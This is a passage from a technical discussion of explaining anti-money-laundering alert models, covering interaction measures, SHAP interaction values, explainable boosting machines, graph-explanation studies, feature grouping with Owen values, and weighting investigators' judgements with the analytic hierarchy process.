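Even the additive model appears to contain an interaction when reviewers read its results as probabilities. Cash alone adds 1.8 percentage points to the 0.8% starting level and the country alone adds 1.2, so a reviewer might expect about 3.8% for both, but the model gives 6.3%. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out three ways to measure an interaction from four cells, and the table applies them to this example.

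| Measure | Value if no interaction | Additive model | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probabilities | 0 | +2.5 points | +19.3 points |
| Ratio of probabilities | 1 | 0.97 | 3.58 |
| Ratio of odds | 1 | 1.00 | 4.48 |

The additive model therefore has a positive interaction, a slightly negative one or none, depending on the scale. The medical methods paper *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that whenever two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale.

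Psychologists have had the same difficulty. People rate statements as truer when they have seen them before, and this effect seemed largest for statements of middling plausibility. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that the data could fit a constant effect of repetition on an underlying scale similar to log-odds. The apparent interaction between repetition and plausibility may have come from converting that scale into probabilities, which leaves less room for change near 0% and 100%.

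Reviewers should agree to use log-odds before they look at any numbers. The example model adds up its terms on that scale, so a result of zero means the model has no extra term for the combination. Investigators can still answer in probabilities or frequencies, which the data scientists convert. A reversal is the only pattern that does not depend on the scale. If cash raises the score for domestic customers and lowers it for customers who send money abroad, it does so in both log-odds and probabilities.

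### Measuring interactions in a complex model

A boosted-tree model has no *CG* term to read, so data scientists have to estimate its interactions from its scores. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) extends Shapley values to pairs for this purpose. The SHAP interaction value of features *i* and *j* is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 2)! / 2(*d* − 1)! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*) ]

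The second bracket is the four-cell test again, with "known" and "unknown" in place of "present" and "absent". The sum averages the bracket's value over every set *S* of other features that might already be known, and the 2 in the denominator splits that average equally between the two features.

For the alert with both warning signs, the reinforcing model's expected score is −3.62 with nothing known, −2.57 with only the cash known, −2.54 with only the country known and −0.65 with both known. The bracket comes to −0.65 + 2.57 + 2.54 − 3.62 = 0.84. It is the same for every *S* because the account's age and tax record do not interact with anything. Cash and country each receive half, or 0.42. Subtracting that share from each feature's ordinary SHAP value leaves its separate effect, 1.05 for cash and 1.08 for country. A report on this alert could list cash (+1.05), country (+1.08), the combination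 (+0.84), the older account (−0.15) and the tax payments (−0.40). In the overlapping model, the combination would be −0.84.

The equal split is a convention, though people apparently find it natural. In a survey described in the 2018 paper, 34 online workers divided a 60-point rise in the risk of a disease between a cough and a fever, and the most common answer was an equal split. The survey required no knowledge of medicine or machine learning, so the result is weak evidence of how investigators would divide credit.

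The interaction value is 0.84 and not 1.5 because some of the extra term is already in the separate effects. One alert in five involves a high-risk country, so on average the term makes cash look 0.3 stronger. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, showed how confusing this can become. Effects can move between single-feature terms and pair terms without changing any score. The reinforcing model, for instance, is identical to

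log-odds = −4 + 2.7*C* + 2.4*G* + 0.6*N* − 0.8*T* − 1.5(*C* or *G*)

where the last term applies if at least one warning sign is present. A reviewer who saw only the −1.5 might conclude that the model discounts combinations.

Lengerich and colleagues propose a standard form for the table of values for a pair of features, in which every row and column averages zero. Their algorithm repeatedly moves the row and column averages into the single-feature terms until the table has this form. In the example, the values become +0.84 for both signs, −0.21 for cash only, −0.36 for country only and +0.09 for neither. The averages depend on how common each case is, so the values change with the mix of alerts. If transfers to high-risk countries rose from 20% to 40% of alerts, the 0.84 would fall to 0.63 with no change to the model. The four-cell test gives 1.5 for any version of the table, so it is the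 better basis for comparison with experts.

SHAP interaction values belong to single alerts. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures an interaction across all of them, in three steps:

1. Fix cash and country at a given pair of values, leave the other features of every alert as they are, and average the scores. Doing this for each pair of values gives the joint effect, *F*(cash, country).
2. Do the same for cash alone and for country alone, and centre all three results on zero.
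3. Calculate how much of the variation in the joint effect remains after subtracting the two separate effects.

H² = Σ [*F*(cash, country) − *F*(cash) − *F*(country)]² / Σ *F*(cash, country)²

The result is 0.09 for both the reinforcing and overlapping models, because squaring removes the sign. In each model, the interaction accounts for 9% of the variation in the joint effect. A bank can use H to find combinations to examine, but not to determine whether the model is right to treat the features as reinforcing or overlapping.

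A high H doesn't mean that an interaction matters much, either. Two features with tiny effects may have a joint effect that is almost all interaction. To find influential pairs, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation in the whole score, which lowers the example's figure to 7%.

### Models that display their pairs

A bank can avoid much of this estimation by choosing a model that shows its interactions. The best-known design is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as part of *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft. Its formula is

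log-odds = β₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Each *fᵢ* is a lookup table for one feature, which reviewers can plot as a curve, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a lookup table for a pair of features, which they can view as a grid of colours. To score an alert, the model looks up one value in every table and adds them. During training, the algorithm builds the single-feature tables first, correcting them one at a time in very small steps. It then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain and keeps the best, ten by default according to *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023). The model includes three-way terms only if someone adds them by hand, as *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise, reviewers who examine all the tables see every interaction in the model.

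The loss of accuracy seems small on card fraud. In Nori and colleagues' test on 284,807 card payments, the EBM had an AUC of 0.975 and XGBoost 0.981. But logistic regression without interaction terms reached 0.979, so these data are a poor test of whether combinations matter. Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, tuned an EBM to 0.983 on what appears to be the same dataset. The dataset's publisher had scrambled 28 of the 30 features for privacy, so experts can see which pairs of features the model uses but can't judge whether they make sense. An EBM with hundreds of tables is hard to review even when its features are readable.

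Earthquake engineering provides a good example of expert review. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an EBM on about 7,300 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where an earthquake makes the ground slide sideways. Strong shaking and shallow groundwater should both make this more likely. But the grid for that pair had a value of −0.7 where both were present, so the combination lowered the predicted risk. The training data contained only 35 such sites, and the ground had moved at two of them.

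Hsiao and colleagues replaced the implausible parts of the tables with values consistent with engineering knowledge, which lowered accuracy by 4–5%. They suspected that a missing feature, such as soil type, explained why so few of the 35 sites had moved. If so, the original value was a fair summary of those sites, and the correction would make predictions for similar ones worse. When a bank's data contradict its investigators' judgement, the bank should look for a missing feature before overruling the data, as in the earlier example of supermarket cash. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends training the full model before experts remove or add terms, which at least lets a bank measure how much each change affects accuracy.

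### Choosing which combinations to show experts

A model with 200 features has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. An investigator who spent one minute on each would need about eight working weeks to review the pairs and more than ten years to review the triples. Putting the features into 20 groups would leave 190 pairs of groups to review, but a review of combinations of individual features has to be selective.

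The bank can start with the strongest interactions in the model. As with single features, it can rank SHAP interaction values by their average size and, to catch rare but powerful pairs, by the largest value in any alert. The standard method runs TreeSHAP twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it unknown, so 200 features need 400 runs. *GPUTreeShap* (2020) describes a faster version for graphics processors whose running time depends on the depth of the trees instead of the number of features. For triples, *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that computes Shapley interactions of any order in tree models.

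Some interactions on such a list will be accidents of training. If the effect of cash is curved and customers who deposit a lot of cash also make many deposits, the model may represent the curve as an interaction between the two. Friedman and Popescu check for this by creating artificial labels from a model without interactions, retraining the full model on them many times, and measuring how large H becomes by chance. An accidental interaction still changes real scores, so the bank should record it, but investigators shouldn't have to invent a reason for it.

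The model's own list cannot include an interaction that the model failed to learn. To find such interactions, the bank needs the combinations named in official lists of warning signs, such as structuring at several branches, and those that investigators propose from experience. Investigators should propose theirs before they see the model's list. It is also sensible to include a few pairs of features whose effects the model simply adds together, because investigators would otherwise learn that every question is about an interaction.

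### Predicting the four cells

Investigators who see the 23.1% first can easily think of a reason for it. A more demanding review has them predict the pattern beforehand:

1. The review team fixes the background, such as an older account with regular tax payments, and describes the four cases in plain words.
2. Each investigator, working alone, estimates how many of 1,000 such alerts would deserve investigation in each case.
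3. Data scientists take real alerts with that background, set the two features to each of the four combinations, rescore the alerts and average the log-odds. They also count the training alerts that belong to each case.
4. They convert the investigators' estimates to log-odds and apply the four-cell test to both sets of numbers.
5. The investigators then see the model's pattern and discuss the differences.

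Suppose one investigator answers 10 for neither feature, 30 for cash only, 20 for country only and 200 for both. The interaction in log-odds is about 1.4, close to the model's 1.5. A colleague gives the same first three answers but 60 for both. The colleague may well feel that the combination is worse than the sum of its parts, since adding up the separate increases would give only 40. But the interaction in log-odds is almost zero, so the colleague's answers agree with the additive model.

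The test is sensitive to small changes in low estimates. If the first investigator had answered 5 instead of 10 for the case with neither sign, the interaction would have dropped from 1.4 to 0.7. A bank should therefore compare the four estimates as well as the interaction, and ask for a range where an investigator is unsure.

The counts from step 3 help interpret a disagreement. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of 8,000 training alerts would occur together less than once on average, so the model's score for that combination is little more than a guess. If a combination occurs in hundreds of alerts and the model's score still conflicts with the investigators' judgement, the bank can reread a sample of those alerts. It may find that either the investigators or the analysts who closed the alerts were wrong.

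### Patterns across accounts

The features so far describe one customer, but many laundering schemes consist of payments between several accounts. In a fan-out, one account sends money to many others, and in a fan-in, many accounts send money to one.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that SHAP fundamentally cannot express such patterns. SHAP divides a score among separate features, they reason, but a large payment is suspicious because of its place in a chain of payments. A high contribution from the payment amount could equally indicate a wealthy client, a theft or one step in a laundering scheme.

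Their example does not fully support the claim. The SHAP chart explains a model that used transaction features such as the amount, year and day of the week. No explanation of that model could include a fan-out, because none of its inputs described one.

Na and colleagues prefer explanations that match a transaction to a known type of laundering and describe it in a short text. They showed 24 professionals two cases with both this kind of explanation and a summary of features, and the professionals rated the new kind higher for trust, clarity and usefulness. Part of that preference may be for prose. A more serious problem is that their formula for selecting an explanation measures how similar a known pattern is to the transaction and to related news, but does not include the model's score. The chosen pattern could therefore be convincing without having influenced the decision, in which case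 the explanation would not be faithful.

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested explanations of network patterns on simulated data with about 5 million transactions, in which the laundering schemes are known. They took five laundering transactions from each type of scheme and used a program called GNNExplainer to identify which surrounding payments had led a graph neural network to flag them. The program searches for the payments that best preserve the network's prediction. They then measured how well these payments matched the true scheme, by dividing the number of payments in both the explanation and the scheme by the number in either. They compared GNNExplainer with a simpler method that reads off the attention weight the network gives to each payment.

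| Scheme | GNNExplainer | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random (a chain of transfers with no fixed shape) | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Fan-in | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Scatter-gather (one account pays many, which all pay one other) | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| Cycle (the money returns to its starting point) | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Fan-out | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Gather-scatter (many pay one account, which pays many) | 8.1% | 12.6% |
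| Stack (money passes through several layers of accounts) | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Average | 21.4% | 10.5% |

Payments picked at random overlapped by 1.0%, so GNNExplainer clearly did better than chance, but only about three in ten of the payments it selected belonged to the scheme. The results leave out an eighth type, bipartite schemes, in which one group of accounts pays another, because none of the scheme's other payments were close enough for the network to use.

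Shahbazi and colleagues blame the same limit for the near-failure on stacks, since only 24% of a stack was within the network's reach. This is doubtful because they scored each explanation only against the part of the scheme within reach. Overlap was also highest for random schemes, although only 54% of a random scheme was reachable. GNNExplainer did worse than the attention weights on gather-scatter schemes, even though these were entirely within reach. With five transactions per type, some of these differences could be chance.

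A low overlap also has two possible causes. GNNExplainer may have misidentified the payments the network relied on, or the network may have detected the scheme from a few telltale payments alone. Uddin and Aziz's removal test would distinguish the two, because if deleting the selected payments barely changes the score, the explanation was wrong.

For most triage models, relational features are a simpler answer to Na and colleagues' objection. A relational feature summarises a customer's links to other accounts, such as the number of people who paid in this week or the share of the money that left within a day. SHAP can give these features weights like any others, and a pair of them can describe a network pattern. For example, it is normal for a shop to receive money from many people and for a payroll firm to pass money on quickly, but an account that does both may be collecting and redistributing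 criminal proceeds. Investigators can predict the four cells for that pair as they would for cash and country.

Relational features capture only the patterns someone has thought to count, which can limit a model's performance. Shahbazi and colleagues gave XGBoost the number of payments into and out of each account, and the average and spread of their sizes. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. XGBoost scored 38% and their best graph network 65%. Two simpler graph networks scored only 26% and 34%, so using a graph model does not by itself improve performance. XGBoost might also have scored higher with features for cycles or rapid onward transfers, which Shahbazi and colleagues left out.

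A relational feature also leaves out names and dates. From a contribution of +0.9 for "many senders this week", an investigator can see what kind of pattern raised the score, but not which accounts to look at. Because the bank defined the feature, it can supply these details by listing exactly which payments were counted.

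## Dividing long feature lists into readable groups

Relational features add to an already long list. A bank that counts senders, receivers and onward transfers over a day, a week and a month, separately for cash, cards and wires, has 27 features before it adds any about the customer. Models with several hundred features are common, and no reviewer can keep that many in mind.

*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) notes that people recognise a photograph of a million pixels at a glance but have to read a table row of 500 columns one value at a time. Even a short list can be hard to read if its labels are unfamiliar. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people whose accounts launderers use to move money. Its analysts at first received a chart of SHAP values with each score. They found the charts slow to interpret because they had to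 know how the data scientists had defined each feature. One bar was labelled `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, which roughly means that incoming payments had jumped compared with the account's longer history.

Long lists also distort the ranking. When many features carry the same information, Shapley values spread the joint contribution among them. Informative features then sink to the bottom of the list, and less useful but independent ones rise. Researchers at Discover Financial Services, a US card company, describe this effect in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021). If the example alert's cash contribution of +0.84 were spread evenly over seven cash features, each would have +0.12 and rank below the new-account feature at −0.15. A reviewer who read only the top of the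 list would miss the main reason for the score.

Reporting related features as one group shortens the list and combines the separate cash contributions into one. The bank then has to decide which features belong together, how to calculate each group's weight, and how to check whether the grouping hides anything.

### Which features people understand

A group of features is hard to understand if the features in it are unclear. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields, including child welfare. In the child welfare project, a linear model with more than 400 features scored each report of possible abuse from 1 to 20, and social workers saw which features had contributed. Most of their confusion came from the features, even though people had chosen them by hand and worded them in ordinary English. One feature read "role of child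 is sibling is FALSE", whereas the social workers preferred plain statements, such as that the child has no siblings. Zytek and colleagues also suggest adding referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total to reduce the overload.

Some experts preferred raw data to summaries. Security analysts found raw network logs more useful than features calculated from them, and doctors often wanted a patient's pulse signal instead of its average. A bank should therefore let investigators open a group to see the features in it and the payments behind them.

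Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features and found only one that measured interpretability in a user study. In a more recent study, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues asked members of the public to rate how understandable each feature was in two datasets, one about telecom customers who switch provider and one about the health of smokers. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most important features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most important. In the health data, age and weight replaced two blood measurements.

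When 60 people compared explanations from the two models side by side, they chose the more understandable features in 62% of the telecom comparisons and 67% of the medical ones. Another 59 people rated explanations on a scale from 10 to 50. The average differences were only 1.0 and 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Both tests measured whether people felt they understood the explanations, without checking whether they did.

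Rossberg and colleagues compared two models with five features each and concluded that using understandable features barely reduces accuracy. On the health data, however, both models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) of about 75%, whereas a model with all 24 features reached 83%. Grouping the features avoids this loss because the model keeps all of them and only the report gets shorter.

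### Three principles of grouping

A bank can group features by behaviour, risk or correlation. Behaviour groups contain features about the same kind of activity, such as cash deposits or card payments. Risk groups contain features that signal the same laundering risk, such as structuring. Correlation groups contain features that rise and fall together in the bank's data, regardless of what they measure.

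Some features fit several groups. Take the amount of cash deposited in the two days before a foreign transfer.

| Principle | Possible groups | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cash activity, foreign transfers or rapid movement of funds | Which part of the behaviour the bank considers central |
| Risk | Placing criminal cash in the bank, moving it out of reach or financing terrorism abroad | The bank's list of risks and the investigators' reading of the pattern |
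| Correlation | Whichever features it follows most closely | The customers in the data |

Grouping features by behaviour is easiest for investigators, because they can tell from the group name which transactions to open, but the same behaviour can signal different risks. Grouping by risk makes it easier to compare the model with the bank's legal duties, but it builds a judgement into the report. If the bank lists a feature under structuring, the grouping won't show readers that it could also point to terrorist financing.

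Grouping by correlation replaces that judgement with a result that depends on the data the bank happens to have. Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.7 with total cash deposits and 0.4 with foreign transfers, so it joins the cash group. If the bank then takes on many money-transfer shops, the correlation with foreign transfers could become the higher of the two, and the feature would change groups without changing its meaning.

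The groups also depend on how correlation is measured. Miroshnikov and colleagues start with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merge the most closely related groups until no two are similar enough to merge. They tried this on seven simulated features that formed three independent groups. Ordinary correlation produced six groups, because it detects only straight-line relationships and some of the features were related by curves. The maximal information coefficient, which also detects curved relationships, recovered the three true groups.

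Grouping correlated features can remove the disagreement between the interventional and conditional definitions of *v*(*S*). In the earlier example, the two definitions gave unusual cash and round sums different shares of the same 0.84, but a group containing both features gets 0.84 under either definition. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for groups treated as single players whenever the groups are independent of each other.

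Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, state that there is no gold standard for grouping and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. A bank could sensibly group features by behaviour for investigators and by risk for compliance staff. Correlation is more useful as a warning than as a basis for grouping, because if two strongly correlated features sit in different groups, retraining the model could shift weight between the groups for no real reason.

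### Feature families in practice

Google Cloud sells banks a product called AML AI, which gives every customer a monthly risk score from 0 to 1. It explains high scores with feature families, Google's name for feature groups. As Google Cloud's *Understand prediction outputs* explains, each family covers a set of behaviours or customer characteristics. Some concentrate on one type of transaction, such as wire, cash, cheque or card, and on one direction, with debits for outgoing money and credits for incoming money. The documentation gives this example for one customer:

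| Feature family | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Unusual rapid movement of funds | 0.8 |
| Unusual card debit activity | 0.4 |
| Unusual wire debit activity | −0.2 |

Google Cloud advises an investigator to start with the rapid movement of funds and then consider the card payments. The wire transfers lowered the score, so the investigator probably doesn't need to inspect them.

That last advice is risky. A family value of −0.2 could come from several features that each lowered the score slightly, or from one at +0.5 and another at −0.7. In the second case, the wires include something suspicious that an investigator should see. The family names also overlap, since money can move rapidly by wire. If this customer received cash and wired it abroad the next day, the warning may appear under rapid movement while the wire family looks reassuring.

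According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for your investigation process*, investigators can find negative values difficult to use, and some banks hide them. Hiding them keeps the screen simple, but reviewers who check the model's criteria need them to see what the model treats as a sign of innocence. Google guarantees explanations only for the customers with the highest scores, so a reviewer may have no family values to help explain why the model passed over a customer.

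AML AI also reports the share of missing values in each family, according to Google Cloud's *Collect model and risk governance artifacts*. This helps readers interpret the attributions, since a family can have little weight simply because the bank supplied little data for it. Customers can request separate documents from Google on how the families work and on how the product covers known laundering risks. A bank that buys ready-made groups should ask for both, because it will have to defend groups it did not design.

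Some Dutch banks define their own feature groups. The Dutch Banking Association recommends intuitive concepts, such as abnormal cash patterns over three months, over technical measures such as the standard deviation of cash deposits. In its sample explanation of a score of 0.97, total cash credits over three months account for 80%, round amounts for 15% and total cash debits for 3%. These labels still read like single features, and an investigator might reasonably group all three under cash.

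### One general model or several focus models

Feature groups can also guide how the model is built. The Dutch Banking Association describes two designs for a bank that has to detect many laundering risks. A general model is a single model with one feature group for each risk. For example, the group for structuring might contain the number of cash deposits per week and per month, and another group might describe dealings with high-risk countries. Focus models are separate, smaller models that each use only the features relevant to one risk. Another model, called an ensemble, can then combine their scores.

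The general model can learn any combination of features, including combinations that span two risks. However, it gives the bank less control, because the bank cannot easily tell how well the model covers each risk and cannot improve coverage of one risk without retraining the whole model.

With focus models, the bank can set a lower alert threshold for a severe risk and rebuild one poor model without changing the others. Analysts can also see at once which risk caused the alert. However, a bank with 40 risks may need to maintain 40 models, and these models only partly capture interactions between risks.

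The ensemble recovers only some of those interactions. It can learn that a high cash score and a high country score together indicate more risk than their sum, as in the reinforcing model described earlier. But suppose the extra risk comes only from round sums of cash followed by foreign transfers. The cash model has already combined round sums with every other cash feature into one score, so the ensemble cannot separate high scores caused by round sums from those caused by other features. The Dutch paper's remedy is to add feature groups designed to capture such interactions. Cash deposited just before a foreign transfer would naturally belong in one of these groups.

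That feature could also go into both the cash model and the country model, whereas a report on a general model normally puts each feature in one group so that the contributions add up. If both models use the feature, the ensemble may count the same cash deposit as two separate warnings.

The Dutch Banking Association also allows banks to use a general model as the base and add focus models to it. This seems the most practical choice for a bank with a few severe but rare risks. The paper accepts a rule-based score in place of a focus model that learns from past cases, so the bank can cover a risk for which it has hardly any examples.

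### Calculating the weight of a group

The simplest way to weigh a group is to add up its members' Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues propose treating each group as a single player instead, so that all its features become known at the same moment. The weight of group *A* is then

φ_A = Σ [ |*T*|! (*g* − |*T*| − 1)! / *g*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*A*}) − *v*(*T*) ]

where *g* is the number of groups and the sum runs over every set *T* of other groups. This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features, and *v*(*T*) is the expected score when every feature in those groups is known.

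The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds only when an alert combines unusual cash, transfers to a high-risk country and a new account. The baseline alert has none of the three. The bank groups cash and country as "money movement" and leaves the new account in a group of its own.

If the features become known one at a time, the score rises only when the third becomes known. Each feature comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values of the two money movement features sum to 2/3. If the groups become known one at a time, money movement comes last in one of the two possible orders, so its weight is 1/2.

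Owen values divide the group's 1/2 among its members. They apply the Shapley calculation twice, first between groups and then within them. The Owen value of feature *i* is

Ωᵢ = Σ Σ [ |*T*|! (*g* − |*T*| − 1)! / *g*! ] × [ |*K*|! (*k* − |*K*| − 1)! / *k*! ] × [ *v*(*Q* ∪ *K* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q* ∪ *K*) ]

where *k* is the number of features in *i*'s group. The outer sum runs over sets *T* of other groups, and *Q* contains all the features in those groups. The inner sum runs over sets *K* of other features in *i*'s own group. In terms of orders, the features still become known one at a time, but each group has to finish before the next one starts.

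| | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual cash | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| High-risk country | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Money movement in total | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| New account | 1/3 | 1/2 |

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Owen values in a group always sum to the group's weight when it is treated as a single player. A bank can therefore publish both the group's weight and its members' weights without a discrepancy.

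The last column shows the drawback of grouping. The model's output depends equally on all three features, but the new account has twice the weight of the cash because it is alone in its group. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, list this as a general property of Owen values: two features that the model treats identically can have different weights if they belong to different groups.

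Adding up Shapley values has the opposite weakness, because a group gains weight when it has more members. If the data scientists split unusual cash into two features that must both be present, money movement's total would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 even though the model's behaviour had not changed. If the group were treated as a single player, its value would stay at 1/2.

However, the weight of a single player depends on how the bank groups everything else. Suppose the effect also requires missing identity documents. Money movement has a weight of 1/2 if the documents and the new account form one group, but 1/3 if they are separate groups. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing group scores calculated under different groupings.

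The two methods often give the same results. Jullum and colleagues prove that they agree if the groups are independent and the model adds up their separate effects. They also agree for interactions between two independent features, since the joint effect is split equally whether the players are features or groups. In one of their simulations, the methods differed widely for curved interactions between pairs of independent features, but the equal split rules out a real difference, so the gap may come from sampling error. The methods differ when groups are correlated or when an interaction involves three or more features spread unevenly across groups.

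Treating groups as players also saves computing time. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than ten trillion. This matters less for tree models, where TreeSHAP is already fast.

For comparison with experts, it is usually better to treat each group as a single player, because experts think about cash or foreign transfers as a whole, regardless of how many columns describe them. Owen values can then show how much each feature contributes within a group. Naudot and colleagues advise using groups as players only when the features form a real unit. Their fraud example combines a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location), because all three describe a suspicious login.

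### How groups mislead

The most serious problem with adding up the contributions in a group is that opposing ones cancel out. If one cash feature contributes +0.9 and another −0.8, the cash group's total is +0.1. A reviewer would conclude that cash hardly affected the score, although the group contains the strongest reason for suspicion and perhaps the strongest reason against it.

This can be hard to notice in real reports. Jullum and colleagues explained a car insurance model with three groups of features: personal information, track record and details of the car. One driver, a single mother of four, commuted 27 miles, and they cite the distance as a reason her personal information raised her predicted risk of a claim. Another driver commuted 42 miles, but she had a PhD and no children at home, and her personal information lowered her predicted risk. Her longer commute presumably raised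 her risk, but the group's single number cannot show that.

The Dutch Banking Association suggests treating features that reduce risk as a separate category. This prevents most cases where features in the same group cancel each other out, such as large cash deposits and a long record of stable takings. It does not help with features that can either raise or lower risk, such as account age.

Splitting or merging groups can also change their rank. In the example alert, cash ranks first with +0.84 and the high-risk country second with +0.72. If the bank reports cash deposits at branches (+0.50) separately from deposits at machines (+0.34), the country moves to first place, even though the model and the alert are the same.

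Hwang and colleagues found similar effects when they grouped the values of a single feature. In a model that predicts income, age was the most important feature for one person, with a weight of 0.99. After they sorted ages into 12 bands, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and it ranked fifth. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. They point out that a company could use such choices to hide its reliance on a protected characteristic. A bank that merges countries into broad regions could hide its reliance on nationality in the same way, even unintentionally.

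Group names can also hide features that reviewers should question. A reviewer may approve a harmless-sounding group such as "customer profile" without asking whether it contains the customer's postcode. In the child welfare project, one social worker noticed that missing birth dates for both parents significantly lowered the predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child. The social worker could object because the feature had its own line. It would probably have gone unnoticed under a heading such as "family details".

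### Testing a grouping

To find out whether the groups make sense to the people who will use them, a bank can ask several investigators to sort the features independently, without seeing the data scientists' version. Suppose two investigators sort six features:

| Feature | Investigator 1 | Investigator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposited this week | Cash | Cash |
| Deposits in round sums | Cash | Cash |
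| Cash just before a foreign transfer | Cash | Foreign |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | Foreign | Foreign |
| New foreign counterparties | Foreign | Foreign |
| Account age | Customer | Customer |

Six features form 15 pairs. The investigators agree on 11 of them, or 73%, because they either both put the two features together or both keep them apart. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since most pairs end up apart in any sorting. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this, with 1 for identical groupings and an average of 0 for random ones. Here each investigator puts four pairs together and they share two, so the index is

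(2 − 4 × 4/15) / (4 − 4 × 4/15) = 0.32

That is low, but the investigators disagree about only one ambiguous feature, cash deposited before a foreign transfer. Without it, the index would be 1. The bank should look at the disputed features as well as the index, because the index could be just as low if the investigators disagreed about the whole scheme.

The bank should check the group names separately, for example by giving new investigators only the names and asking them to place each feature. If the postcode is listed under "customer profile" but nobody puts it there, either the name or the group is wrong.

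A bank can also test whether groups made by people explain the model better than automatic ones. In *CafGa* (2025), a study of language models, participants built explanations from groups they chose themselves. Experts then compared each of these explanations with two automatic ones and picked the most informative about the model's reasoning and correctness. A bank could use the same design with investigators and real alerts.

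Data scientists can detect cancelling by comparing a group's net contribution with its gross contribution, which ignores the signs. For members at +0.9 and −0.8, the net is 0.1 and the gross is 1.7, so 94% of the gross contribution has cancelled out. Any group with a high percentage should appear with its members listed. The check has to cover individual alerts, because a group can look consistent on average and still cancel in the cases that matter.

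Finally, the bank can recalculate the results under another reasonable grouping. Suppose the six features contribute as follows to one alert: cash deposited this week +0.5, round sums +0.2, cash before a foreign transfer +0.6, high-risk countries +0.4, new counterparties +0.1 and account age −0.2. Adding up the members gives these totals:

| Group | Investigator 1's grouping | Investigator 2's grouping |
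|---|---|---|
| Cash | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Foreign | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Customer | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Both groupings support the conclusion that cash and foreign transfers outweigh the customer's history. They don't establish whether cash or foreign transfers matter more, because that depends on which group includes cash before a foreign transfer. The bank can report that feature separately, which gives cash +0.7, cash before a foreign transfer +0.6 and other foreign activity +0.5.

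## Finding out what experts weigh, and how reliably

Readable feature groups make the model's criteria easier to discuss, but the bank also needs the investigators' criteria in a comparable form. It can ask investigators how much weight they give each feature, or infer the weights from their decisions on a set of cases. The stated and inferred weights can differ, because people do not always decide the way they say they do.

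### Asking for weights

In a direct rating, each investigator divides 100 points among the features according to their importance. This takes only a few minutes, but "importance" is as ambiguous here as "weight" is in a report on the model. One investigator might give 40 points to a court order freezing the customer's assets, thinking of how much it matters when present. Another might give it two, thinking of its importance across all alerts, few of which involve such an order. The two may agree about court orders but have interpreted the question differently. It is better to ask about a single comparison: if two alerts are identical except that one has transfers to a high-risk country, how much more likely is that one to deserve investigation?

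The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, replaces the points with pairwise comparisons. An investigator takes two features at a time and states how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. The answers fill a table, and each feature's weight comes from the geometric mean of its row. (Saaty's own calculation uses an eigenvector, which gives the same result for three features.)

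| | Cash | Country | New account | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cash | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| High-risk country | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| New account | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

This investigator rates cash twice as important as the country, and the country three times as important as a new account. Cash should then be six times as important as a new account, but the investigator answered four. AHP's consistency ratio compares this kind of inconsistency with that found in random answers. By convention, an investigator should reconsider if the ratio is above 0.1, and here it is only about 0.02.

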